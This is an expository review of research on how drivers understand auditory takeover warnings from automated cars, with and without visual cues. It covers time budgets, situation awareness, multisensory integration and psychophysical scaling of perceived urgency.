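# How drivers understand auditory takeover warnings, with and without a visual cue

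## What a takeover warning has to tell the driver

A takeover request is an automated driving system's signal for the driver to resume control of the car. Cars that drive themselves only on some roads and in some conditions need this signal because they eventually reach a situation they cannot handle, and the driver may be looking elsewhere when they do. Designers usually include a sound because drivers can hear it without facing its source. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have spent more than a decade timing drivers' responses. How much of the request drivers understand is a narrower question and is harder to measure.

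Suppose a driver is reading a phone while the car travels at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway. A stationary vehicle blocks the lane ahead. A run of fast beeps begins seven seconds before the car would hit the vehicle, which is then about 233 metres away.

The driver may need to know five things at this point. The first is that there is a signal and that it comes from the car, not the phone. The second is how urgent it is. The third is the referent, the event or condition that the warning stands for, which here is a stopped vehicle but could also be a failed sensor or the end of the stretch of road on which the system works. The fourth is where the problem is, since a blocked lane and a car coming up on the left require the driver to look in different directions. The fifth is what to do, which might be to brake, change lanes, or just hold the wheel and carry on.

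The beeps convey only part of what the driver needs to know. The driver can hear them, and the designer chose a fast rate to suggest urgency, but they don't distinguish a stopped vehicle from a failed sensor, or left from right. If the driver knows that they mean "take over", it is from an earlier explanation or an earlier drive. The driver has to look up to learn the rest. This makes it hard to work out afterwards what the sound itself conveyed, because a driver who steers neatly round the obstacle may have learned everything useful by looking through the windscreen.

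Official guidance in the United States contains a similar list. Campbell, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving*, advise designers to tell drivers when they must take control, why, and, if the system needs a specific input, how. They say that a simple "take control" message may be enough when time is short, with fuller reasons left for less urgent situations. However, a driver who does not know why the automation stopped may try to switch it back on while the same condition still holds.

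### Partial and conditional automation

How much the driver already knows when the beeps start depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard most of this research follows, sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, according to the roles of the driver and the system. At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must respond to a takeover request. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page explainer from the US road safety agency, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request."

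The driver in the example is using a phone, so this is Level 3 driving. Some Level 3 systems may let drivers send texts, read or watch a video, according to *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a manufacturers' briefing from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. The briefing adds that after some mechanical failures the driver may have to take over without a request.

A Level 2 driver who hears beeps should already be watching the road, while a Level 3 driver may know almost nothing about the scene. The difference is less clear in practice, because the SAE levels define what the driver and the system are supposed to do, not what the driver actually does. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, in a car that seemed to drive itself through real traffic jams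 but was driven by a hidden human. The assessors were told they could take their eyes off the road, but they mostly kept watching it. Several attributed this to their profession or doubted that ordinary drivers would do the same, and they were probably right.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that some manufacturers have paused Level 3, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which it works. Others still plan to release it. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that General Motors plans to introduce its eyes-off system on that model. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027. Because few Level 3 cars are in everyday use, most of what researchers know about takeovers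 comes from driving simulators.

### From the first beep to a steady car

The seven seconds in the example are the time budget, which is how long the driver has to act after the takeover request. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that seven seconds was a common choice. The experiments they tabulate used budgets of two to sixty seconds, mostly between about four and eight, and the researchers who ran them recommended five to fifteen. Speed accounts for part of the spread. One study in the review judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. If the budget is very long, a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may mistake the request for a false alarm.

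The blocked-lane case follows a 2013 experiment. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave 32 BMW employees a visually demanding task, half of them on a tablet, while a simulated car drove them along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. A vehicle in front hid a crash in their lane. As that vehicle swerved away and revealed the crash, a tone sounded and an icon lit up in the instrument cluster. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and the other half had seven.

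After the takeover request, the driver responded in roughly this order: looked away from the task, looked at the road, put their hands on the wheel, and made a first deliberate input. Gold and colleagues defined that input as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 percent of its travel, and treated anything smaller as steadying. A careful driver also checked the mirror and used the indicator at some point in the sequence. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the interval from the request to the first deliberate input, as do many other researchers, though some measure only until the hands touch the wheel.

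Drivers given five seconds of warning acted sooner than those given seven. They braked after 2.06 seconds on average, compared with 3.10, and steered after 2.27 seconds, compared with 3.65. Gold and colleagues judged that they also acted worse, because they checked mirrors and blind spots less, relied more on the brake, and in three cases made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The comparison was small, with 15 drivers against 13 after exclusions, and the groups did not differ significantly in peak acceleration, a fair measure of how violent a manoeuvre was. The contrast with drivers who had been driving the same route by hand is firmer. Even with seven seconds of warning, peak accelerations after a takeover were two to three times those of the manual drivers.

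The mean takeover time across the literature is around 2.7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues stress that some drivers respond much more slowly, and a time budget based on the mean would be too short for them. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues also criticise designing for the average driver in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. They cite a review in which people took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to resume control when nothing pressed them to hurry. Liang and colleagues would prefer the system to predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre. For example, a driver who first brakes at 3.1 seconds has 3.9 seconds left to complete the manoeuvre, and the car has already covered 103 of the 233 metres.

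The takeover also continues after the driver's first input. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*) combined data from two simulator experiments and found that weaving and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. The studies they reviewed gave drivers about six seconds on average, so a typical participant would reach the obstacle before driving steadily again.

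### The signals a designer can choose from

Guidelines from the U.S. Department of Transportation divide in-car sounds into simple tones, earcons (short musical patterns with an assigned meaning), auditory icons and speech. Simple tones and earcons are both abstract sounds, which have no natural link to their referent. An auditory icon is a recognisable everyday sound that serves as a warning. Researchers have also tried looming sounds, which grow louder as though something were approaching. Light and vibration can accompany any of these or replace them. For the driver with the phone, the options might look like this:

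| Signal | Example for the blocked lane |
|---|---|
| Abstract sound | A run of identical fast beeps |
| Auditory icon | Skidding tyres, or a car horn |
| Speech | A voice saying "Stopped car ahead, take over" |
| Looming sound | A tone that swells over one or two seconds |
| Dashboard icon | A pair of hands on a steering wheel, lit in red |
| Head-up display | A frame around the stopped vehicle, projected into the driver's view of the road |
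| Light strip | A row of LEDs flashing along the windscreen |
| Vibration | A buzz in the seat |

Campbell and colleagues recommend sound for short messages that call for immediate action, and visual displays for complicated or spatial ones. For takeover requests, they recommend signals to more than one sense. They also cite advice from a European project, CityMobil, to limit spoken or otherwise complex sounds to three or four units of information, and fewer if the driver must react at once. The voice message in the table is already close to that limit.

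A driver holding a phone could mistake a vibrating takeover warning for an incoming message. In an experiment on urgency coding published by NHTSA, participants sorted signals into urgent warnings, status notifications and social notifications, such as an incoming message. For every vibration tested on its own, the most common answer was a social notification.

### What counts as understanding

Campbell and colleagues split the comprehension of a message into three stages: extraction, which for a sound means hearing it completely and accurately; recognition, which means telling it apart from other messages; and interpretation, which means connecting it to what it refers to. Explaining why some sounds fail at one of these stages requires theories of hearing and attention, but a simpler definition is enough for judging experiments. A driver comprehends a warning to the extent that he or she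 can correctly state, or show by acting, what the designer meant it to convey, in time for that to be useful. Comprehension can be partial. For example, a driver may understand that the beeps are urgent but not know what they are about.

Whether drivers understand a warning also depends on practice. Campbell and colleagues write that drivers can learn virtually any message, even a bad one, after enough exposure. Gold and colleagues' participants had already encountered the tone and icon in a practice drive and had been told to take the wheel when the request came, so the results can hardly show whether the tone would mean anything to a driver hearing it for the first time. They also cannot show what the tone or the icon did alone, because the two always came together.

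Experimenters measure comprehension in several ways, which do not all capture the same thing. The simplest is to play a sound and ask how urgent it seems. The rating measures perceived urgency, which may have little to do with situational urgency, or how soon the driver must act. It may also reflect more than urgency. When NHTSA tested warnings at three loudness levels against background noise, ratings of urgency, noticeability and annoyance all rose with loudness and correlated closely with one another.

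A rating has no wrong answer, so a stricter test asks the listener to name the urgency level or what the warning refers to, or at least to pick the right category, as in the sorting experiment above.

In a simulator, researchers usually record reaction time and often check whether the first manoeuvre was correct. In the blocked-lane case, braking to a stop or moving into the empty middle lane after a mirror check would count as correct, and swerving onto the hard shoulder would not. Some also ask questions about the scene, such as which lanes were free, to measure situation awareness, which is perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 empirical studies, counts 23 factors that influence situation awareness during takeovers, so a poor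 score may have causes other than the warning. A good score doesn't show whether the driver learned the answer from the warning or from looking at the road.

Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of takeover quality, including lane position, collisions, heart rate and self-rated workload. These indicators can conflict. A long minimum time to collision, meaning that the car never came close to hitting anything, suggests a safe takeover, but the driver may have achieved it by braking abruptly.

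A fast reaction does not prove that the driver understood the warning. The NHTSA sorting experiment included a surprise signal with no real threat behind it, and the urgent version still tended to bring drivers' attention back to the road sooner and produce larger drops in speed. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready in every scenario, perhaps because it is a reflex. Gruden and colleagues describe drivers in an earlier experiment who braked and then did nothing further to avoid the collision. A slow reaction does not prove confusion either, since Gold and colleagues' seven-second group reacted later and checked more.

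One of the Dutch assessors described pressing the takeover buttons automatically at the red screen and beep, perhaps before being ready, because the signal set off "a sort of alarm system in your body". Others responded and then wondered what the request had been for. When the screen turned red with no problem on the road, one assessor's first thought was "What am I doing wrong?" The sample is tiny, and the experimenters could trigger some requests at random, so sometimes there was no cause to find. But a real system can also request a takeover because of something the driver can't see, and an experienced driver may then guess the wrong reason.

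## Theory: what a sound can convey without sight

The Dutch assessor who wondered "What am I doing wrong?" had noticed the request but did not know the reason for it. An abstract sound cannot convey a reason to someone who has not already learned what the sound means.

Suppose a car may request a takeover because of a stopped vehicle, a failed sensor or the end of the permitted stretch of road, and the next lane may be free or occupied. That makes six situations. They all sound alike if the car has one beep pattern, and some must still share a sound if the designer codes three levels of urgency. Two situations that differ only in whether the lane is free are the most likely to share a sound, because the driver has equally little time in both.

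A designer could assign a different pattern to each situation, but drivers might hear the rarer patterns too seldom to remember them.

Sounds also fade. A driver can look at an icon again but must wait for a beep to repeat. It is also hard to tell from a sound where something is. The beeps come from a loudspeaker in the cabin, wherever the hazard may be, and listeners misjudge the location of sounds even in the laboratory. *Assessing the Role of the ‘Unity Assumption’ on Multisensory Integration* (2017), a review of how people combine the senses, describes experiments in which a flash shifted the apparent position of a simultaneous sound a few degrees towards the flash. Cinema audiences similarly hear voices from the loudspeakers as coming from the actors' lips.

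### How far a beep gets

Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness has three successive levels: perception, understanding and anticipation. *Effects of Modality, Urgency and Situation on Responses to Multimodal Warnings* (Politis, 2016) applies them to driving. At Level 1, the driver knows where the other vehicles and obstacles are and how the car is moving. At Level 2, the driver understands that the car and a vehicle ahead are on a collision course. At Level 3, the driver foresees the crash and can act to prevent it.

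At Level 1, the driver with the phone learns from the beeps only that the car has issued a request. The beeps don't give any vehicle's position, so the driver has nothing yet to understand at Level 2. A fast rhythm does suggest that something will happen soon, which gives the driver a rough Level 3 forecast without the perception and understanding that should support it. Braking is a natural response, since it requires less knowledge of the neighbouring lanes than steering does. Drivers in Gold and colleagues' study did rely more on the brake when they had less warning, though time pressure alone could explain that.

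The Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model traces a warning from its source, through a channel such as sound or text, to a receiver who must notice it, keep attending to it, understand it, believe it and be motivated to act. A beep is good at getting noticed, and it holds attention while it lasts. But it tells a driver who has learned its meaning little more than "take over".

A driver can understand a warning without believing it. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, used the C-HIP model in a simulator experiment with 80 drivers, who received three alerts about an approaching emergency vehicle, one of them false. At their first encounter with the vehicle, drivers who had already had a false alert held it up by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true.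 All of them had heard or read the same plain Swedish sentence, so comprehension can hardly explain the difference. By the next true alert, the gap had almost closed. Drivers are probably more likely to disbelieve a beep than a sentence, because a beep offers no explanation when the road looks empty.

The two models can lead to different assessments of the same driver. Someone who hears the beeps, trusts them and grabs the wheel has passed every stage of C-HIP for the message "take over", but may still have almost no situation awareness. Politis also describes a model of alarm handling by the ergonomist Neville Stanton that helps explain why. In Stanton's model, an operator who recognises a routine alarm goes straight to a known correction, while one who does not know the cause has to investigate. A driver with seven seconds has to do this by looking through the windscreen.

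### Why a sound suits a driver whose eyes are busy

Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory explains why people can do some pairs of tasks together more easily than others. It treats mental capacity as several limited supplies instead of one. According to *Multiple resources and performance prediction*, two tasks interfere more if they draw on the same side of any of four divisions:

| Division | One side | The other side |
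|---|---|---|
| Stage | Perceiving and thinking | Responding |
| Sense | Hearing | Vision |
| Code | Verbal | Spatial |
| Visual channel | Focal | Ambient |

*Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* describes focal vision as the kind used to read and to recognise objects and symbols, mostly at the centre of gaze. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field and picks up orientation and movement. It works well at the edges of that field, so a person can walk straight while looking at something else.

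A driver reading messages on a phone is using focal vision and language. A dashboard icon also needs focal vision, so the theory predicts that the icon will work poorly and beeps will work well. A spoken warning doesn't need vision either, but it competes with the reading for language, so it should lose some of its advantage. It should lose less if the driver is instead playing a game that involves steering shapes around a screen. A flashing light strip could reach the driver through ambient vision, as long as the driver doesn't have to read it.

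Weibull and colleagues compared the two senses fairly directly. Half the drivers heard the sentence and half saw it in the instrument cluster. Those who heard it delayed the emergency vehicle by 3.4 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 for those who read it. An earlier experiment with a spoken alert and a dashboard sign had found no significant difference, but the wording also differed in that experiment. The new result fits Wickens's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people can't read a sign they aren't looking at.

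An experimenter can separate these explanations only by putting the visual message where the eyes already are. Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt, in *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources*, did this in a laboratory task. Participants steered a simulated vehicle while entering phone numbers that they either heard or saw. The visual numbers appeared at positions ranging from 45 degrees away from the steering display to directly on top of it. Participants entered the numbers better when they heard them.

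The experiment also compared multiple resource theory with a rival idea, auditory pre-emption. A sound starts abruptly and soon disappears, so a listener tends to drop other work and deal with it at once. On this view, people respond faster to sounds but do worse at the interrupted task. Politis cites a simulator study by William Horrey and Wickens in which drivers responded faster to phone numbers they heard than to numbers they read, but also drove worse while listening, at least when there was no hazard. Multiple resource theory would not have predicted the worse driving.

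Pre-emption is mostly helpful in a takeover request, because the warning should interrupt the driver's phone use. It could become a distraction a few seconds later if a voice is still talking while the driver is judging a gap in the traffic.

### Why vision still settles the manoeuvre

Once the driver has the wheel, ambient vision is enough to keep the car in its lane. Horrey and Wickens's drivers did this while reading digits, with little sign of interference until a hazard appeared. Horrey and Wickens attributed the interference to competing demands on focal vision, which the drivers needed to recognise a particular danger on the road but were already using to read the digits. The driver in the blocked lane also needs focal vision to recognise a stationary vehicle, find the mirror and judge the speed of any vehicle in it.

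The information also goes out of date quickly. Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, give 150 words a minute as a normal rate for spoken warnings. At that rate, "Stopped car ahead, take over" lasts about two seconds, during which the driver's car covers 67 metres. A vehicle in the next lane travelling 20 km/h faster gains 11 metres on it in that time, which may be enough to close a gap that was open when the voice began.

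Arabian and colleagues describe an experiment by Joost de Winter and others that recorded where people looked. Participants watched videos of a blocked lane and chose which way to steer, while hearing sounds that pointed towards the free lane, pointed towards the hazard, or had no direction. They responded faster to the directional sounds, but looked at the relevant obstacles and mirrors largely regardless of the sound. A sound may therefore speed up a decision without guiding where people look.

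### Visual dominance

A well-known laboratory finding seems to support a stronger claim, that vision can override a sound even when a person could easily hear it. In 1974 the psychologist Frank Colavita asked people to press one key for a tone and another for a light. On a few trials the tone and light came at the same time, and participants almost always pressed only the light key. Many said afterwards they had not noticed the tone. The same thing happened when the tone seemed twice as intense as the light.

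The size of this Colavita effect depends a good deal on the instructions. Hirst, Cragg and Allen combined 70 experiments in *Vision dominates audition in adults but not children*. In many of the early ones, experimenters asked for a single response to whichever signal the participant recognised first, and participants responded only to the light on 38 to 98 percent of the paired trials. Camille Koppen and Charles Spence later told people to press both keys, and the figure fell to between 0.9 and 12.1 percent, but people still responded only to the light more often than only to the sound. Across the adult studies, the difference averaged about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. Children aged 6 to 12 showed no reliable effect, though only two studies had tested them.

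A sound can speed up a person's response to a light even when they don't notice the sound. In one of Koppen and Spence's experiments, described in *The Colavita Visual Dominance Effect* (2012), people who missed the tone pressed the light key after 563 milliseconds on average, compared with 582 when there was no tone. The chapter proposes that signals compete in the brain, that vision usually wins, and that a person who has already responded to the light may never become aware of the sound. Consistent with this, when experimenters made both signals faint, a light made people worse at detecting a tone, but a tone did not make them worse at detecting a light.

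Hirst and colleagues found a less clear pattern in the response times, since pairing the signals slowed responses to lights and tones by similar amounts. They suspect this happened because most experiments used separate keys and timed only the correct responses, so participants had to resist pressing for the light alone.

Much of this may not carry over to a car. Koppen and Spence found the effect only when the sound started between about 35 milliseconds before the light and 150 milliseconds after it. A driver who is looking at a phone hears the beeps well before seeing the road, so the view through the windscreen falls outside that range. A dashboard icon that lights up with the first beep falls inside it, but if both mean "take over", missing one of them does no harm. It would matter only if the sound carried something the icon did not, such as a direction. The effect also disappeared when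 nine in ten trials paired the sound with the light, and in many cars the takeover sound always comes with its icon.

A 1963 experiment hints that long, dull drives could reverse which signal drivers miss more often, a light or a sound. People watched a light and listened to a sound for three hours, waiting for either to cut out for an instant. They missed more interruptions to the sound in the first half-hour but more interruptions to the light in the last two hours, perhaps because they were tired and had begun to look away or close their eyes.

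The Colavita effect is therefore a poor explanation of why drivers rely on their eyes in a takeover. They do so because they can see the other cars but mostly cannot hear them.

### When two signals count as one event

Whether a driver treats a beep and a light as one request or two depends partly on what psychologists call the unity assumption, a person's belief that signals from different senses belong to the same object or event. Konrad Körding and colleagues expressed this belief as a probability. Let *p* be how likely the person thinks a common cause is before considering the details. Then:

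P(one cause, given the signals) = *p* × P(signals if one cause) ÷ [*p* × P(signals if one cause) + (1 − *p*) × P(signals if two causes)]

Suppose a beep and a flash arrive so close together that the timing is four times as likely if they have one cause as if they have two. A driver who initially saw a 50 percent chance of a shared cause should end up 80 percent sure of one. If the driver started at 20 percent, perhaps because the phone has been beeping all morning, the same timing should raise that only to 50 percent.

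People are more likely to combine signals that are close in time and space. The evidence that a match in meaning has the same effect is less consistent. *Assessing the Role of the 'Unity Assumption' on Multisensory Integration* reports that people found it harder to tell whether a voice or moving lips came first when the voice matched the speaker, which is what we would expect if they had merged the two. Seven experiments with musical notes, everyday actions and monkey calls found no such effect. Matching didn't change the Colavita effect either. People overlooked a bark as often with a picture of a dog as with a picture of a cat. Designers therefore can't assume that drivers will combine the sound of skidding tyres and a picture of a car more readily than a beep and a lamp.

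Arabian and colleagues combine visual dominance and the unity assumption to recommend playing a directional sound slightly before the matching visual cue. Drivers in their study did steer sooner when the road came into view after the spoken word.

### Two reasons why a second signal may help

If drivers take over faster with a beep and a light than with a beep alone, the reason may be integration, in which the brain combines the two into a stronger signal than either alone. It may also be substitution, in which the light reaches drivers who missed the beep because of loud music, and the beep reaches those who were looking down. Designers need to know which it is, because integration would justify timing the two signals carefully, while substitution would justify choosing signals that rarely fail together.

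Average response times can't show whether drivers combine a sound and a light or respond to whichever registers first. Even in the second case, called a race, responses to the pair will be faster on average than responses to either signal alone. In 1982 the psychologist Jeff Miller showed that, in a race, the share of responses to the pair by any given moment cannot exceed the share to the sound alone plus the share to the light alone. Suppose 30 percent of drivers respond to a beep within 800 milliseconds, and 20 percent to a light. A race allows at most 50 percent for the pair, and 44 percent if the two signals succeed or fail independently. If 60 percent respond to the pair in that time, the drivers must be combining the signals somehow.

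Blocking one channel is a cruder test but suits a simulator better. If the light only substitutes for the beep, it should help drivers who can't hear and do almost nothing for drivers who hear perfectly and are free to respond. If the two signals integrate, drivers who perceive both clearly should also benefit, though less as the signals move apart in time. The experimenter has to block the sound completely. Integration is often strongest when each signal is weak, so a benefit in moderate noise would fit both explanations. The light must also carry no new information. An icon of a stopped car, for example, might help only because it conveys something the beep doesn't.

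The effect of a second signal also depends on the type of response. Hirst and colleagues note that people usually respond faster to a pair of signals when one key serves for both, and more slowly when each has its own key. Reaching for the wheel is like pressing the single key, because both signals call for it, while choosing between braking and changing lanes is more like having separate keys. A second signal could easily make drivers reach for the wheel sooner without changing how quickly they choose between braking and changing lanes.

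### The case for sound

A sound's main advantage over a visual warning is that it can reach a driver who is asleep or has turned to the back seat. People also respond to sound slightly faster, but this matters far less. In Koppen and Spence's experiment, people responded to a tone alone about 43 milliseconds sooner than to a light alone. A car at 120 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time.

Sounds may also have a special connection with danger. *The Colavita Visual Dominance Effect* reports that in many species, sights tend to guide the pursuit of food and other rewards, while sounds guide avoidance. In one experiment, people facing electric shocks appeared to favour sounds over lights, but they had been asked to respond to whichever signal came first, so the experiment may have measured the perceived order of the signals instead of dominance. A later experiment used caffeine to raise arousal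 in 15 people, and vision dominated as much as before.

Looming sounds could signal that something is approaching without any training. The chapter cites a finding that such sounds make the visual parts of the brain more excitable before conscious perception. If this is right, a looming warning might help prepare the driver to see.

Explanations of this kind are called ecological because they appeal to what sounds mean in the natural world. Russo and Jones (2007), in *Urgency is a non-monotonic function of pulse rate*, tested two such explanations. In the first, people respond directly to a high rate of events, without first forming an impression of speed or pitch. In the second, the sound reminds them of agitated speech, which is faster and higher than calm speech. Since pitch is a rate of vibration, Russo and Jones reasoned that urgency might keep rising with rate, from slow pulses to a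 high tone.

Russo and Jones played bursts of noise to 30 people at rates from about 3 to 200 per second. Perceived urgency rose up to about 18 pulses per second, fell as the pulses blurred together, and rose again once they had fused into a tone with a clear pitch. Nine other people pressed a button at each sound while doing a tracking task. They responded fastest at the two peaks, in about 385 milliseconds, compared with 524 for the slowest pulses. Russo and Jones concluded that urgency depends on perceived speed and pitch, not on rate itself. This rules out the simplest ecological account, but it doesn't show whether the association with speed and pitch is innate or learned, because the listeners, who were about 21 years old, had presumably heard electronic alarms all their lives.

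Even if fast and rising sounds are urgent by nature, they convey "soon" or "approaching" but not which lane. Speech could be more specific, since each of the six situations at the start of this section could have its own sentence, which drivers would understand without learning a new code. So the argument that sound can't fully specify the situation applies fully only to abstract sounds.

Speech also has problems. The driver may need to hear the whole message before its meaning is clear. "Left" could mean that the hazard is on the left or that the escape route is. The car must also identify the problem before it can describe it, and this is least certain when a sensor has failed. A system that can detect a free left lane reliably enough to announce it could perhaps have changed lanes itself.

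### What each account predicts

Several of these accounts could be true at once, since they concern different parts of a takeover. Each could also fail separately:

| Account | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract sounds have arbitrary meanings | Untrained listeners can judge a beep's urgency but only guess at its referent | Untrained listeners name the referent reliably |
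| Multiple resources | Sound's advantage over a visual signal grows as the driver's other task becomes more visual, and speech helps less during reading | The advantage is the same whatever the driver is doing |
| Vision settles the manoeuvre | A beep changes when drivers look up; covering the road for a second afterwards spoils their choice of lane | Drivers choose the right lane as often with the road covered |
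| Visual dominance | Drivers miss a sound's direction more often when a light starts with it than when the light starts slightly later | The timing of the light makes no difference |
| Integration | Responses to two signals beat the limit for a race | The gain never exceeds what a race allows |
| Substitution | A second signal helps mainly when the first is blocked or the driver is busy | Drivers who perceive the first signal clearly gain just as much |
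| Ecological urgency | People with little experience of electronic alarms find the same sounds urgent | Their ratings follow a different pattern |

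## Rating studies and surveys: how urgent a sound seems

People can say how urgent a beep seems without having heard it before or knowing what it is for. Psychologists have collected such judgments since the 1980s, at first for aircraft cockpits and hospital wards, where many alarms were too loud and too insistent. Roy Patterson, a hearing researcher, had proposed a gentler kind of alarm, which can become more urgent without becoming louder. *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings* (Hellier and Edworthy, 1989) describes how to build one. The designer starts with a pulse of sound lasting 100 to 300 milliseconds, plays it several times at varying pitches and intervals to make a burst of a second or two, and repeats the burst with silences in between so that people can still talk to each other.

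### From a ranking to a formula

Hellier and Edworthy belonged to a group in Plymouth, England, that first tested which changes to a sound affect how urgent it seems. In *Improving auditory warning design*, Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991) report clear and consistent effects for a sound's basic pitch, its overtones, and the way each pulse swells and fades. Speed, rhythm, pitch range and melody also mattered. The group then composed 13 warnings and predicted how listeners would rank them for urgency. The predicted and actual rankings correlated strongly.

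A ranking tells a designer that faster beeps are more urgent, but not how much faster to make them. For that, the group used a law that the American psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1957, which relates the strength of a sensation to the physical quantity behind it:

U = kS^n

In the power law U = kSⁿ, U is perceived urgency and S is the sound property the designer changes, such as the number of pulses per second. The constant k depends on the units, and researchers find the exponent n by experiment. If n is 1, doubling S doubles the urgency. Urgency grows more slowly than S if n is below 1, and faster if n is above 1. Taking logarithms gives log U = log k + n log S, so ratings that fit the law fall on a straight line with slope n when both axes are logarithmic.

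In their 1989 experiments, Hellier and Edworthy played bursts made from one 200-millisecond pulse to 12 psychology students. The students heard the bursts in threes and picked the most urgent and the next most urgent. They then gave each burst a number from 0 to 100, with 100 for the most urgent sound they could imagine, and tried to give a sound that seemed twice as urgent twice the number. Psychologists call this rating method magnitude estimation.

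The exponent was 0.69 for the number of times a two-note figure repeated, 0.61 for speed and 0.49 for the length of the burst. In all three cases, a straight line accounted for at least 99 percent of the variation in the average ratings. In the speed experiment, the silence between pulses ranged from 950 milliseconds down to 9. The fitted equation predicts an urgency of about 29 out of 100 for the slowest burst and about 83 for the fastest. Pulses began 5.5 times as often in the fastest burst as in the slowest, and the predicted urgency was 2.8 times as high.

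The exponent depends heavily on how researchers define speed. The silence between pulses shrank by a factor of more than 100, so anyone who defined speed by the silence alone would get an exponent of about 0.22 from the same ratings. Exponents from different laboratories are comparable only if the researchers measured speed the same way.

### Why speed works better than pitch

In a second paper, *Improving auditory warning design*, Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) used Stevens's law to scale how perceived urgency changes with four properties of a sound: speed, pitch, repetition and inharmonicity. Inharmonicity is how far a note's overtones depart from whole-number multiples of its basic frequency, and a very inharmonic note sounds more like a clang than a musical tone. Russo and Jones quote exponents of 1.35 for speed and 0.37 for pitch from Hellier and Edworthy's later overview of this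 work, *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings* (1999).

Suppose the car in the blocked-lane example beeps twice a second at a pitch of 500 hertz, and the designer wants the warning to seem half as urgent again. The constant k cancels when one urgency is divided by the other, which leaves:

1.5 = (new S ÷ old S)^n, so new S ÷ old S = 1.5^(1/n)

To make a warning seem 1.5 times as urgent, a designer can raise the rate from 2 to 2.7 beeps a second (2 × 1.5^(1/1.35)) or the pitch from 500 to about 1,500 hertz (500 × 1.5^(1/0.37)). Another step of the same size would need 3.6 beeps a second or a pitch of about 4,500 hertz, which is above the top note of a piano. A designer who wants three levels of urgency would therefore reach the limit of usable pitch long before the limit of usable speed.

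Hellier and colleagues tested whether such steps can be added together. They calculated equal steps of urgency for three of their four properties, combined the steps in a new set of sounds and predicted how listeners would rank them. The predicted and actual rankings were highly correlated, but some properties contributed more than others even though the steps should have been equal. One explanation they offer is that one step takes up more of the usable range for some properties than for others, as the piano example suggests for pitch.

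These calculations are used for urgency mapping, which means matching how urgent a warning seems to how urgent the situation is. Haas and Edworthy (1995), in *Modeling the perceived urgency of multitone signals*, describe a serious mismatch between the two in some environments. Stevens's law predicts only how urgent the sound will seem, so the designer must judge the urgency of the situation separately. A situation with a time budget of seven seconds may be more than twice as urgent as one with fourteen, because if looking up and changing lanes takes five seconds, the driver has two seconds to spare instead of nine.

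### Measuring again in a driving context

The Plymouth listeners had no task other than listening. Gonzalez, Lewis and Baldwin (2012), in *Revisiting pulse rate, frequency and perceived urgency*, repeated the measurements in a driving context under four experimental conditions. They concluded that pulse rate conveys urgency more reliably than pitch, but that its link with urgency may have weakened since the early 1990s.

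*Take-over requests in highly automated driving* (Bazilinskyy, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2018) reports exponents for pulse rate from 0.47 to 0.77. These are far below the Plymouth group's 1.35, but the group's earlier figure of 0.61 falls in the middle of the range. Whether the exponent seems to have declined therefore depends on which Plymouth experiment is the baseline. If it did decline, people may have got used to electronic beeps, which were much more common by 2012.

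The exponents make a large practical difference, as the last column of this table shows:

| Source | Property | Exponent | Increase needed to raise urgency by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellier and Edworthy, 1989 | Repetitions | 0.69 | 1.8 times |
| Hellier and Edworthy, 1989 | Speed | 0.61 | 1.9 times |
| Hellier and Edworthy, 1989 | Length | 0.49 | 2.3 times |
| Hellier and Edworthy, 1999 | Speed | 1.35 | 1.35 times |
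| Hellier and Edworthy, 1999 | Pitch | 0.37 | 3.0 times |
| Russo and Jones | Pulse rate, 3 to 18 per second | 1.10 | 1.4 times |
| Russo and Jones | Pulse rate, 35 to 200 per second (heard as pitch) | 0.32 | 3.6 times |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Pulse rate | 0.47 to 0.77 | 1.7 to 2.4 times |

A designer who trusted the exponent of 1.35 would raise the rate from 2 beeps a second to 2.7. If the true exponent were 0.61, the warning would seem only about 20 percent more urgent, and drivers might not notice the difference. Spacing the levels widely and testing them on drivers would be safer than relying on any one exponent. However, speed needs a smaller change than pitch in every comparison in the table.

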